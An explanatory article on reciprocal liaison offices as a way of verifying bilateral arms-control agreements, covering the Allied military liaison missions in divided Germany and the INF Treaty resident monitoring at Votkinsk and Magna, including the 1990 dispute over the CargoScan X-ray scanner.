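# Reciprocal liaison offices as a means of verifying bilateral arms control agreements

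## What a reciprocal liaison office is and what it can verify

A reciprocal liaison office is an arrangement in which two states each station staff on the other's territory, or alongside the other's officials, to check or discuss what the other has promised. Rival governments have used such offices since 1946, mostly to support agreements about armed forces and nuclear weapons. In some, staff had the right to watch a factory gate or tour a military zone, while in others they had a desk and a telephone but no right to look at anything. In every case, the question is whether people who live and work with the other side can keep an agreement credible.

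*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a research centre in London, gives a workable test of "credible" verification. Verification is good enough if it has a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time for the other party to act. It cannot provide certainty, but it doesn't need to, because a government considering cheating cannot be sure of escaping detection either. Enemies need verification most, because even a small or accidental breach looks dangerous between them, but they are also the least willing to let the other side's people near their own forces.

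Under the American and Soviet treaties of the 1970s on long-range missiles, each side relied on satellites and other intelligence, with no inspectors on the ground. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, was the first agreement between the two to provide for continuous on-site monitoring. That cooperation has since declined. Russia announced in February 2023 that it would suspend its participation in New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). By April 2026, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation was calling the challenges to arms control "significant and unprecedented" (*Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, 2026).

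### Verification, transparency and reciprocity

UNIDIR defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which is the judgement political leaders make from that data. Under the second definition, liaison office staff monitor, and their government verifies by weighing their reports against satellite images and other information.

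A transparency measure is agreed access or information that is meant to build confidence but not to prove compliance. For example, advance notice of a military exercise keeps a neighbour from mistaking it for an invasion, but does not reveal how many tanks are in the depots. A liaison office set up only for transparency can therefore fully serve its purpose while a violation goes on somewhere else.

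Reciprocity means that each party holds a matching right. UNIDIR treats it as close to a rule of negotiation, since a state that wants to intrude on its rival will normally have to accept equal intrusion. In the INF Treaty negotiations, the United States wanted to monitor a Soviet missile plant because one permitted Soviet missile looked like a banned one from the outside. No American missile raised the same problem, but the Soviet Union still received the right to monitor a plant in Utah. Equal rights need not lead to equal use, though. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear forces, the United States monitored a Russian plant while Russia monitored none, because American factories had stopped making the relevant type of missile.

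The sending party is the state that supplies the staff, and the host is the state where they work. States that exchange embassies already observe each other to a limited extent. The *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961; Centre for International Law text), the treaty that governs embassies, includes among a diplomatic mission's functions learning about conditions in the host country "by all lawful means" and reporting home. But the host may close areas for reasons of national security and forbid branch offices outside the city where the embassy is located. None of the listed functions gives a diplomat the right to enter a missile factory. A liaison office is worth negotiating only if it gives its staff access, or a counterpart to talk to, that an embassy lacks.

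### Four arrangements

In a resident presence, the sending party's personnel live near one of the host's sites and have regular access to it under an agreement. They see little beyond that site, and sometimes only its gates. American inspectors, for example, lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk and continuously monitored what left through its gates, a practice called portal monitoring. In a looser version, the residents have a right to travel instead of a fixed post, as the Allied military missions in occupied Germany did.

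A joint office puts staff from both parties in one organisation. They may see only what the two governments have opened to the office, which can be a great deal or nothing. The Argentine-Brazilian Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is the example with real inspection rights. It is attractive because both governments receive the same findings, which neither can easily dismiss as the other's propaganda.

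With paired offices, each government staffs an office in its own country, and an agreed communications link connects the two. The staff see only what the other government decides to send. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up under a 1987 agreement, work this way around the clock.

The last arrangement, a commission that only meets periodically, hardly counts as an office. Officials and technical experts meet, usually in private, and see only documents and each other. The Special Verification Commission of the INF Treaty met in Geneva 26 times in 13 years, by the U.S. State Department's count, or about twice a year. Its designers deliberately set no fixed timetable. An older American-Soviet commission had to meet twice a year, and UNIDIR explains that both sides had been tempted to raise issues just to have something to discuss at the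 scheduled sessions. Because a commission costs little, it is a natural baseline for judging a standing office, which has to do something that two meetings a year cannot.

### Observing, clarifying and carrying messages

An office may do three different jobs. To observe compliance, it needs a right of access and usually some instruments. To clear up ambiguous events, it needs someone on the other side with the knowledge and authority to answer. To carry messages, it needs a reliable line and a duty officer available at any hour.

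The INF inspection protocol, available from the Federation of American Scientists, contains a procedure for the second job. An inspector who saw something puzzling promptly asked the host's escort about it, and the escort had to provide the clarification needed to resolve the doubt during the inspection. If a doubt about an object or building at the site remained, the host photographed it at the inspectors' request. Unresolved questions went into the inspection report with any photograph. The leader of a resident team wrote this report monthly, the host could add comments, and both sides signed it.

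The three jobs should be judged separately, though people often combine them when they call an office a success. A message line can work for decades while carrying false figures, because the sending government writes the messages. Fast clarification is valuable because it removes innocent misunderstandings, but a government that is cheating on purpose will have an explanation ready. A resident team can measure every railcar that leaves a plant without having any power to settle what the treaty's words mean.

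Treaty commissions show the same gap between handling technical issues and handling compliance concerns. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that the commissions resolved many technical issues, but their ability to resolve compliance concerns often depended on politics. UNIDIR points to the structural reason. With only two parties, nobody can break a deadlock, and the aggrieved side is left with unilateral measures, including withdrawal from the treaty. Having settled many technical issues is therefore poor evidence that an office could have handled a serious accusation.

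### What a standing presence adds, and what it misses

Satellites can cover a whole country without anyone's permission, but they are poor at detecting activity underground, small operations inside large building complexes, and work the host does at night to avoid them. Short-notice inspections get people inside, but only briefly. Under the INF protocol, the host had up to nine hours to bring inspectors to a site after they named it, and the visit normally lasted no more than 24 hours. START I limited the most common inspections to two a year at any one facility.

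A resident team is also present on the days when visiting inspectors would not be. Inspectors who have watched a plant's shipments for two years know their usual size, timing and paperwork, so they will notice departures from the pattern that a visitor could not. They can ask about anything that looks wrong that same morning, whereas raising it through the INF commission, at its average pace, might have taken months.

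UNIDIR finds that human inspectors have an advantage over instruments because they take in the broader picture and notice things that nobody briefed them to expect, so the host cannot be certain what they will spot. It grants that instruments might do most of this work more cheaply. Cameras and scales run continuously at a constant standard, their readings are easy to compare, and the parties can set them to collect only treaty-relevant data. Inspectors are expensive to keep in the field, and they vary in skill and dedication. Hosts also dislike how much inspectors can notice, since an observant one may learn military or commercial secrets unrelated to the agreement. The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host covers equipment with shrouds, switches off certain computers, or confines inspectors to particular areas. These measures protect secrets but also reduce the inspectors'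 advantage over instruments by limiting what they can observe.

A resident team cannot see a site that the host has not declared. Inspectors at an INF plant could travel within 50 kilometres of it with the escort's permission, but the protocol hosted by FAS allowed such travel "solely as a leisure activity". Short-notice visits under the treaty also went only to declared facilities, so a secret plant could be found only through satellites or other intelligence.

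The resident team still makes secret production harder. Because the team watches the gate of the declared factory, a government that wants to cheat has to build and hide a second one, and any banned item found outside the agreed locations is plainly a violation. But UNIDIR warns that a violator may use the verification system to claim a "clean bill of health". A host that cheats elsewhere can point to years of accurate, signed reports from a well-run office at an innocent site.

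### Protecting and removing staff

People who live in a rival country to monitor its weapons need legal protection, which comes mostly from diplomatic law. The law professor Eileen Denza explains in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* that this law works because every state both sends and receives envoys, so its own representatives abroad are "in a sense hostages" who may suffer if it mistreats the envoys of others. Two liaison offices restrain their hosts in the same way, provided both are staffed. If one side withdraws its staff, the other side's remaining staff lose some of their protection, though the embassies still provide a good deal. This restraint can also fail completely, as it did when Iran's revolutionary government let the occupiers of the American embassy in Tehran detain its staff for more than a year.

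Resident monitors have most of the privileges and immunities of diplomats. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, part of START I, bars the host from arresting them, entering their living quarters or seizing their papers, and exempts them from prosecution and most taxes. Only the sending party can waive the immunity. The operations center lacks the protection that other offices have, presumably so that the host can check the equipment inside. In return, the monitors must obey local law, stay out of the host's internal affairs and do no business on the side.

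A liaison office's communications may be less secure than an embassy's. Denza considers secure communication probably the most essential of all diplomatic immunities, and embassies are allowed to use codes and sealed bags. INF inspectors had a right to call their embassy, but on telephone lines that the host provided and could presumably listen in on.

Under START I, each side could list up to 300 monitors, and the host had to issue visas valid for at least 24 months to those it accepted. Long visas and a large list make rotation possible, the planned replacement of staff after a fixed term. The host had more power to refuse resident monitors than visiting inspectors, evidently because governments wanted more say over who would live in their country. It could object to an inspector only if that person was under indictment on its territory, had a criminal conviction or had been expelled before.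 It could object to a monitor simply because it found the person unacceptable, and the U.S. State Department text sets no limit on how often.

A host can have staff removed quickly. Under the Vienna Convention, it may declare a diplomat persona non grata at any time without explanation. But START I requires grounds, such as a crime or a breach of the inspection rules, after which the sending party must promptly recall the person. Because the list includes other people, one expulsion need not close the post. A host that wants fewer monitors can also keep refusing replacements, which draws less attention.

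### Measures for comparing the cases

Five measures make it possible to compare offices that otherwise have little in common. Access covers what the staff may see, how often, with which instruments and under how much host control. Attendance is the share of the agreed time or meetings for which a party's staff are present. It is measured separately because a right of access is useless when no staff are there to use it.

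Duration is easy to count but can mislead unless it is considered together with attendance. The INF Treaty allowed 13 years of monitoring and the two sides used all 13, whereas an office without an end date might last far longer with no staff present.

Disputes settled is the hardest of the five to score. A large number of complaints may mean that the office is catching problems early, or that the two governments have started using it as a place to quarrel. James Leonard, a retired American ambassador, had the second possibility in mind when he wrote, in his preface to Tulliu and Schmalberger's lexicon *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), that recrimination over a badly negotiated agreement can erode the confidence the agreement was meant to build. The score should depend on whether questions got answers that both sides accepted, and on how serious the questions were.

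A liaison office can end through planned expiry, slow abandonment or sudden closure by one party. An orderly end suggests that the office worked well, but it doesn't guarantee that the agreement will survive. Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, but the United States left the treaty in 2019 after years of accusing Russia of violating it.

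## The military liaison missions in Germany, 1946 to 1990

The military liaison missions were resident in the other side's part of Germany, and their members had a car, a pass and the right to drive around it. British, American and French missions worked in the Soviet occupation zone, which became East Germany, and Soviet missions worked in the three Western zones, which became West Germany.

### Three agreements and 63 passes

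In late 1944, while planning the occupation, the Allies agreed that each zone's commander would have military representatives from the other zones attached to him. According to von Kostka's *Licence to spy*, no two of them did this until more than a year after the German surrender. The British and Soviet commands signed the Robertson-Malinin Agreement in September 1946. In April 1947, the Soviet command signed the Huebner-Malinin Agreement with the Americans and the Noiret-Malinin Agreement with the French. Long's *Brits Behind the Iron Curtain* describes the British agreement as a way for the two armies to settle misunderstandings before they turned into a confrontation.

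The British mission, BRIXMIS, could have 31 members, the French mission 18 and the American mission 14. The Soviet command could send missions of the same size to the Western zones. A bigger Western mission therefore meant a bigger Soviet one, which may be why the later French and American agreements set lower numbers.

The American text has 17 short articles, which Clarke (1962) reproduces in full in *Brief of Report of Meetings Between the Commanders in Chief*. It gave every member a permanent pass for "complete freedom of travel", without escort, except in "places of disposition of military units". To enter a headquarters, unit or factory under the other army's control, a member had to apply, and the host had to act on the request within 72 hours. The American mission had quarters at Potsdam, just outside West Berlin, and the Soviet mission near Frankfurt. Each mission had its own radio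 station, couriers with diplomatic immunity, and buildings outside the host's jurisdiction.

The agreement required the missions to maintain liaison between the two commanders and their staffs, and to do some consular work for their own nationals. It had no expiry date. It set no rules on what members could observe or photograph, or on what a sentry or policeman could do to stop them. Most of the trouble over the next four decades came from those two gaps.

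The limit of 14 applied only to passes. USMLM's *1982 Unit History*, the American mission's internal account of its year, lists 59 authorised posts. Analysts and other support staff worked in West Berlin, where they needed no Soviet pass, so the mission could use all 14 passes for touring and liaison. *A rear echelon facility* notes that East Germans supplied the Potsdam house with its utilities and household staff, so security was another reason to keep the real office in the West. The house could be nearly empty. DVIDS records that only one American airman was there in June 1965 when a crowd of about 75 people broke into the grounds and smashed windows. Attendance at the official address is therefore a poor measure of the mission's activity, because its members were mostly out on the road.

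### One tour, from the bridge to the protest letter

Mission members called a trip through East Germany a tour. The three Western missions divided the country into three areas, swapped areas every few weeks and met weekly to avoid duplicating each other's work. They almost always had teams in the field. Von Kostka counts six teams, two from each mission, while the University of Potsdam's *The Potsdam Missions* (2019) gives a figure of ten tours under way at any given time.

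An American crew was normally two people because the mission had so few passes. The British had enough passes for a third, so they could keep a better lookout. Crews wore uniform and drove cars with distinctive mission plates. After crossing the Glienicke Bridge from West Berlin into Potsdam, they had to lose whoever was following them, usually the Stasi, East Germany's security service. One participant told Gottlieb (*Military Liaison Mission operations*, 1985) that crews went in at 90 miles an hour, late at night, so that the Soviets would not see where they were.

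The crew then had to avoid the restricted areas. The 1947 text closed only the places where units were stationed, but the Soviet command drew much larger permanent restricted areas on a map and added temporary ones for exercises. Von Kostka estimates that these usually covered 25 to 33 per cent of East Germany. 16va.be's *Soviet anti-MLM reporting card*, a card for Soviet troops, confirms that the Soviet commander alone set the boundaries, although the missions could use motorways that crossed a restricted area. Soviet and East German troops also put up signs in four languages forbidding the missions to pass. British crews did not obey signs that matched no notified area, and took them as a hint that there was something interesting behind them.

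At the target, the crew photographed equipment, noted unit markings and counted vehicles. If soldiers caught them, the crew refused to deal with East Germans and asked for the local Soviet commandant. He checked their passes and often wrote a report of the offence. The Soviet External Relations Branch in Potsdam, which handled the missions, could then arrange the crew's release.

Soviet treatment of detained crews could be almost friendly, but it could also be rough. In 1982 an American car got stuck in deep mud near Cottbus, and a Soviet patrol detained the crew. The commandant returned their passes, ordered his troops away from the car, and had a Soviet vehicle tow it to the motorway. On 19 May that year, Soviet soldiers forced their way into another car through the sunroof, confiscated the equipment and tied the crew's hands.

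The longest detention of 1982 shows how a protest worked. On 1 August, Soviet troops tried to ambush an American tour at a railway siding in Elstal, near Potsdam. The car escaped, but a Soviet officer was hurt, and Soviet troops stopped the crew at the Glienicke Bridge and held them for almost 24 hours. The mission chief demanded their release in writing, and a few days later he sent his regrets about the injured officer. On 27 August the American commander in Europe, General Frederick Kroesen, protested to his Soviet counterpart, General Mikhail Zaitsev. In a reply that arrived on 4 September, Zaitsev denied any Soviet misconduct and asked for better discipline from the American mission. The letters did not settle who was at fault, but the tours continued.

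Soviet or East German troops detained eight of the mission's 586 tours that year, or about one in 73. According to a 1983 mission memorandum quoted in Brewer Thompson's *Getting Clobbered*, there were usually 10 to 15 detentions and other incidents a year, two or three of them serious.

### From liaison to tolerated spying

Stewart (2022), in *Huebner-Malinin Agreement creates Military Liaison Missions*, dates the change of purpose from liaison to intelligence collection to the late 1940s, as relations between the former allies worsened. Von Kostka finds it in top-secret documents from 1952. In 1982 the American mission's own history still gave liaison as its primary task, and described its secondary, confidential task as exploiting its liaison status to collect intelligence. The mission's activity that year suggests the opposite order of priority. Its tours covered about 641,000 kilometres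 and produced more than 1,000 intelligence reports, while its chief or his representative met the Soviet side seven times.

Stewart, a U.S. Army intelligence historian, credits the American mission with most of the technical intelligence the United States had on Soviet army equipment, and with the first identification of the T-80 tank and the SS-21 missile. Crews also collected documents discarded by Soviet units, which analysts used to study morale, health and manning. The analysts concluded that Soviet forces were considerably less ready than earlier estimates had assumed.

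Soviet commanders knew what the tours were for. They could have ended them by cancelling the agreements, but they chose to regulate them. USMLM lists their methods: larger restricted areas, closer surveillance, slow replacement of pass holders, more ambushes, expulsions and protests. The two sides developed unwritten rules through these measures. In 1982, for example, Soviet troops made clear that tours should stay out of the Satzkorn rail sidings during military activity, though the mission noticed no general tightening of restrictions.

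Officers could still use the liaison channel to clarify ambiguous events. On the morning of 29 September 1982, the head of the Soviet liaison branch urgently asked to see the American chief. A train had been standing at the Marienborn checkpoint since the previous night, supposedly because the Americans had not notified the East German railway. That afternoon the American chief produced a copy of the notification letter. The Soviet colonel, surprised and apparently relieved, blamed the East Germans and promised to get the train moving. This was a favorable case because the question was factual, a document could answer it, and the two officers already knew each other.

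### The Potsdam talks of April 1962

The missions faced a much harder test in March 1962, when East German police fired on an American mission car near Gotha. In a separate incident, a member of the British mission was seriously wounded. The American command put guards around the Soviet mission in Frankfurt, and the Soviet command put guards around the American house in Potsdam. On 5 April General Bruce Clarke, who commanded the U.S. Army in Europe, drove to Potsdam to meet Marshal Ivan Koniev, the Soviet commander in Germany.

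Clarke wanted a promise that nobody would shoot at his people again. He said that over two and a half years the American mission had suffered about 60 incidents, five or six of them involving gunfire. The Soviet mission had suffered about 20, none involving gunfire. Koniev replied that he knew of only the latest incident, although he had brought a list of American violations. He said he had already expressed regret by letter, and that this expression of regret included the assurance Clarke wanted.

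The main difficulty was East Germany's status. Clarke argued that the Soviet command had signed the agreement and must make the East German police respect it, as the West German authorities did on their side. Koniev answered that East Germany was a sovereign state whose police enforced its own laws. Accepting Clarke's argument would have meant admitting that the country was still a Soviet occupation zone. Clarke's proposed rules, under which police would report offences to the responsible headquarters instead of punishing crews on the spot, raised the same problem.

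Koniev took a break of about half an hour, during which his staff took a telephone call. He came back with a handwritten statement that the missions would resume normal operations by one minute past midnight, on the basis of the 1947 agreement. Clarke accepted it. Soviet soldiers removed the guards and barrier in Potsdam within ten minutes, and the Americans promised to do the same in Frankfurt within half an hour.

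This settled the dispute only in part. The commanders restored both missions' access in one afternoon, and Koniev offered quick investigations and, on request, a Soviet officer at the scene of any incident. But when an American general asked whether the statement meant "they will not shoot", Koniev said that the matter was closed, and the two sides agreed to carry on without a rule about force. The record comes from American note-takers, who had no reason to understate the result.

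### The deaths of Mariotti and Nicholson

The use of force grew again from the late 1970s, with rammings and beatings. In one incident in March 1979, an American car rolled over twice, and its tour officer was off duty for four weeks. In March 1984 a military truck rammed a French mission car and killed its driver, Philippe Mariotti. Brewer Thompson attributes the ramming to East German troops, and the Allied Museum's *Mission Accomplished* cites Stasi files as clear evidence that it was not an ordinary accident. The French mission stayed in Potsdam after his death.

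A year later, on 24 March 1985, a Soviet sentry shot Major Arthur Nicholson of the American mission, who was unarmed and reconnoitring a tank range. The sentry let him bleed to death, according to Military Times' *Officer remembered 30 years after Cold War killing* (2015). The American government called the shooting unprovoked. The Soviet government said Nicholson had been illegally photographing a military installation and was running away, according to Papers Past's *Shooting leads to talks*.

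Within a week the two governments agreed that their commanders should meet, and on 12 April General Glenn Otis and General Zaitsev talked for four and a half hours in Potsdam. They met at the Soviet officers' club and then at the American mission house, as Clarke and Koniev had done. The U.S. State Department announced that the Soviet side had agreed not to permit force or weapons against the mission (Los Angeles Times, 1985), a promise Clarke had failed to get in 1962. The American demand for an apology and compensation was referred to "higher authority".

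In the spring the Soviet command issued a new map of restricted areas, and the Western commands restricted the Soviet missions in return. By October the closed areas covered 40 per cent of East Germany, according to *Review of MLM Situation for Discussion with SECDEF* (Kolt, 1985). Kolt, the American national intelligence officer for Europe, described talks in which the two sides would first agree on "rules of behavior" and the Soviet command would then offer a map closing only 25 to 30 per cent. The Soviet negotiators also wanted crews to obey every order from a sentry and to respect the restriction signs. The British and French disliked the talks and preferred to rely on the original agreements.

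Kolt expected little from a new document. He argued that what mattered would be the orders Soviet troops actually received, their behaviour in the field, and the American reaction to serious violations. The next shooting, in September 1987, supports him to some extent. It injured an American driver despite the 1985 pledge, but this time the Soviet side apologised outright. In 1988 the Soviet defence minister also apologised for Nicholson's death, though without compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apologize for Killing U.S. Officer in 1985*.

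### Did the missions give warning and reassurance?

Stewart credits the missions with giving every government involved some reassurance that the other side was not preparing for war. Von Kostka writes that by the end of the 1950s the Western powers regarded the missions as an outstanding early warning system. Neither account describes a case in which a mission report changed a government's mind, so both claims need more specific evidence.

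The 1982 history describes how the tours checked whether a Soviet troop rotation was routine. Every April and October, the Soviet Union flew conscripts into East Germany and flew home soldiers who had finished their service. The airlift began just as Soviet units were out of barracks for a burst of exercises at the end of their training cycle, so it looked roughly like a reinforcement before an attack. The tours saw the older soldiers leaving their garrisons for the airfields as the new ones arrived. They also found that garrison activity then fell to its seasonal low, that the training areas were not in use, and that the places where troops would gather before a deployment were empty. The mission concluded that the rotation gave no sign of preparation for war.

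In July 1982 the missions followed the Warsaw Pact exercise Main Thrust 82, which brought Polish troops into East Germany. Crews from all three missions recorded the early deployment of command and support units, and American crews saw the Polish troops arrive by 14 July and their last train leave on 26 July. Seeing the troops leave was as important as seeing them arrive, because an exercise can be used as cover for leaving forces in place.

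This is decent evidence that the tours could distinguish routine movements from threatening ones, because the account was written at the time for internal use and names the indicators that the crews checked. But the mission was telling its superiors how useful it was. The history does not show that anyone in Washington was worried about the rotation, or that satellites and intercepted signals had left it unclear whether the rotation was routine. And since no Soviet attack came, nobody can know whether the missions would have given warning of one.

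Reassurance required a constant presence because a finding that nothing threatening was happening soon went out of date. Crews had to keep confirming it, so the mission tried to have ground tours in East Germany at all times. Being allowed across the bridge was itself informative, since a government about to attack would probably have shut the tours out first.

Restricted areas were the obvious weakness, because a commander who could set their boundaries could decide much of what the tours missed. By the American mission's account, every Soviet division in East Germany exercised at least once in 1982, but in each half of the year the missions failed to see some of them in the field. The American mission thought that those divisions might have trained without crossing territory open to the missions.

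The missions did not verify any arms treaty. They had no agreed limits or declared numbers to compare with what they saw, so a crew that counted 40 tanks on a train could report the number but could not say whether it was too high. They also had no right to inspect a particular building. Resident inspectors at missile plants later had all three.

### How the Soviet missions used their rights

The Soviet missions held identical passes and also toured to collect intelligence, but much less of their record is public. The mission in the British zone reportedly also ran agents, making its work more covert than that of BRIXMIS, whose members wore uniforms and drove marked cars. In Clarke's 1962 figures, the Soviet mission in Frankfurt had a third as many incidents as the American one. Soviet crews may have taken fewer risks, or, as Clarke claimed, the West German police may have treated them better.

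The Western powers probably needed their missions more than the Soviet Union needed its own. Soviet officers in West Germany could read in newspapers much of the kind of information that Western crews risked detention to collect in East Germany. In December 1982, the Soviet liaison branch asked the Americans to return a Soviet soldier who had supposedly crossed into West Berlin, and its only source was an article in *Die Welt*. Even so, the Allied Museum finds that Moscow declined to cancel the agreements, despite East German resentment, because it did not want to lose the intelligence its own missions gathered in the West.

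### Why the missions lasted

The best explanation for the missions' long life is that both sides wanted the intelligence they gathered. This also kept the missions staffed. Liaison officers have little reason to turn up when they have nothing to discuss, but the Western crews had something to look for every day, whether or not the two commands were talking to each other. Kolt found in October 1985, a little over six months after Nicholson's death, that all four governments still wanted the missions to continue.

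Each side could also retaliate against the other's mission. The guards of 1962 and the restricted areas of 1985 both led to matching measures, and in both cases the two commands then looked for a way to lift them together. Kolt wanted to use retaliation deliberately, by penalizing the Soviet mission whenever Soviet troops went too far. Retaliation did more to keep the missions in existence than to protect their members, because it began only after someone had been hurt.

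East Germany bore the intrusion and gained nothing from it, but it was not a party to the agreements and could only harass the tours, not expel the missions. SWR2 (2011), a German broadcaster, brought together a British tour officer, Peter Williams, and the former East German sergeant who had nearly killed him while acting under orders against a British mission car. An agreement between two outside powers could survive this hostility, although it endangered the crews.

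Koniev told Clarke in 1962 that the 1947 agreement existed only because the German question was unsettled, and that he hoped a settlement would make it unnecessary. Both sides kept their missions open until 2 October 1990, the day before German reunification.

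## Resident inspectors at Soviet and American missile plants, 1988 to 2009

When the military missions in Germany closed in October 1990, American inspectors had been living beside a Soviet missile plant for more than two years. They worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Pentagon set up in January 1988 to carry out INF Treaty inspections. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, was a former chief of the American mission in Germany. The inspectors at the plant had far less freedom than a touring crew, because they could watch only one factory, and only from outside.

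*On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) gives the fullest account of the first three years, based partly on interviews with inspectors and escorts. Harahan, the agency's historian, wrote it as an official history and is proud of the agency, but he describes the quarrels in detail.

### A difference of 20 centimetres

The two governments agreed to destroy about 2,700 missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and to build no more. The ban on production was hard to check at Votkinsk, a closed city of 100,000 people in the Urals. Its factory had assembled the SS-20, a banned two-stage missile, and would continue to assemble the SS-25, a three-stage intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' first stages, canisters and railcars looked alike. One clear difference was the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres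 in the SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, an online copy of Harahan's chapter on the two plants. Satellites could not detect this 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister in a railcar, so someone had to check on the ground.

*A Status Report on INF Inspections* notes that the American side pressed hardest for a permanent team at the gate. But Soviet negotiators in Geneva proposed letting the team weigh, measure and image the railcars.

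In return, the Soviet Union could monitor Hercules Plant No. 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile until 1987. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at its site around the clock. They could watch the exits and walk the perimeter but could not enter the plant. The perimeter was 4.7 kilometres long at Votkinsk and about 3.2 kilometres at Magna.

The right to monitor the plants lasted 13 years at most, and both sides could lose it after three. If, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union went 12 consecutive months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one, monitoring would stop at both the Soviet and American plants until production resumed.

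### From the declaration to the monthly report

At Magna, the United States had to declare any vehicle leaving the plant that was big enough to hold a missile stage at least as large as the Pershing II's first stage, and send it down a specially built road to the Soviet inspection area. The Soviet inspectors used a tape and a measuring rod to check whether the cargo exceeded 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. At Votkinsk, Soviet officials announced when a railcar carrying a missile was about to leave, and the Americans measured it as it came out. The Americans always worked in pairs, with Soviet escorts and linguists present.

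The inspectors could monitor everything that left the plants, so they did not have to rely on the host to tell them which vehicles to check. By mid-1989 the Americans had an infrared scanner that measured the outside of each truck and railcar, and a computer that determined whether the vehicle could hold a banned item, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989).

If a railcar did contain a missile, the Americans then had to establish which type. They planned to pull the railcar through CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. They could also choose a missile at random, up to eight times a year, and have the Soviet side open the end of its canister so they could look inside.

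Opening eight canisters a year was a useful deterrent against large-scale cheating but a weak one against hiding a single missile. Suppose 60 missiles left the plant in a year and the inspectors opened eight canisters at random. If one of the 60 was an SS-20, they would have a 13 per cent chance of finding it. If ten were, the chance of finding at least one would be about 79 per cent. X-raying every shipment would let inspectors detect even one, so the American government did not consider the monitoring fully operational until the scanner worked.

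The inspectors recorded their measurements on agreed forms, which went into the team's monthly report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk* reports that there were two originals, one for each government, so neither could later produce its own version of the figures. The monthly report also included any unresolved doubts about a railcar, with any photographs.

Problems that the two teams could not solve went to their governments and then to the Special Verification Commission in Geneva. Disagreements from the two plants took up much of the commission's first 18 months. In December 1989 the two sides signed a Memorandum of Agreement that covered nearly every aspect of the work, from radios for perimeter patrols to visits by inspectors to their embassy. It also lowered the length threshold at Magna from 3.68 to 3.25 metres. Resident inspectors can show a commission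 that meets only occasionally which rules are missing, as these teams did after trying to work without them.

### The scanner dispute of 1990

CargoScan was the only part of the monitoring that ran behind schedule (The Moscow Times, 2015). Opponents of the treaty in Washington, such as Senator Jesse Helms, cited the delay as proof that arms control could not be verified. American technicians installed the X-ray source in January 1990, tested it and declared it ready. In late February Soviet officials objected to the joint operating procedures, the X-ray safety rules and the storage of images on magnetic tape. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the new memorandum already authorised the machine and the way his team would use it.

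On 1 March the Soviet side declared a missile shipment. Peterson's inspectors measured the railcar, established that it held a missile and asked to scan it. The Soviet officials refused because they had not yet agreed that the scanner was operational. Both sides then agreed to put the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where the Americans watched it constantly for eight days.

On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that they were taking the railcar out and that more would leave without scanning. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States its treaty rights. He had photographs taken and used one of his canister openings on the missile, and the Soviet side complied. Two more railcars left the same day after being inspected manually but not X-rayed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) dated the departures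 to Saturday, 10 March, and reported only a delay of "at least a day". Harahan's chronology is more detailed and probably more reliable, since he wrote later and had access to the staff involved.

Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. According to the newspaper, the Soviets wanted to make sure that the machine photographed no more of the missile than was needed to measure it. That would also explain their objection to the tapes, since the Americans could study a stored image at leisure. The Soviet position also had some basis in procedure. The copy of Harahan's chapter at FAS lists Soviet approval of both the equipment and the operating procedures among the steps still outstanding in June 1989.

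The two governments sent small delegations to the plant. George Look, a Pentagon representative on the Special Verification Commission, led the Americans, and Lev Kokurin of the Soviet defence industry led the Soviets. After five days with the people who ran the site, they agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and kept the scanner within the terms of the memorandum. FAS records that the scanner was imaging the railcars by the end of March, about four weeks after the first refusal.

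The Americans lost little evidence. Three missiles left without an X-ray, but the Americans had looked inside the canister of at least one, and they had previously worked for 20 months without any scanner. The dispute was serious because it concerned a right that the United States had specifically negotiated. It also came while the two governments were negotiating START I, when the Senate would want to know whether the Soviet Union honoured such rights. Peterson could document the refusal within hours, but he had no power to settle the dispute. Experts settled it at the site, where they could go through the machine's operation with the people who used it.

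The same newspaper report described a second complaint. East Germany had secretly possessed 24 SS-23 missiles, a banned type that Votkinsk had also assembled. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty took effect, but the American government was not satisfied with that explanation. Inspectors at the plant gate could not have detected missiles that had left before inspections began.

### Who lived at Votkinsk

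The first American team had 24 members, mostly officers and other agency inspectors. From mid-August 1988 contractors took over most of the work. Hughes Technical Services won a $1.8 million contract to run and maintain the equipment, and supplied up to 23 of the 30 residents, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The planners wanted to keep the new agency's staff small and thought contractors would suit a job that meant living at the site. The company sent engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, data specialists, physician assistants and chefs. The commander, his deputy and the treaty specialists came from the agency and dealt with Soviet officials.

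All the residents took turns at the monitors. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse from California who arrived in February 1991, described working 12-hour shifts several times a week in a small metal building full of equipment. The residents lived on about 2.5 acres (one hectare) and had to ask 24 hours ahead if they wanted to leave. The Soviet side often refused, and it sent an escort when it agreed.

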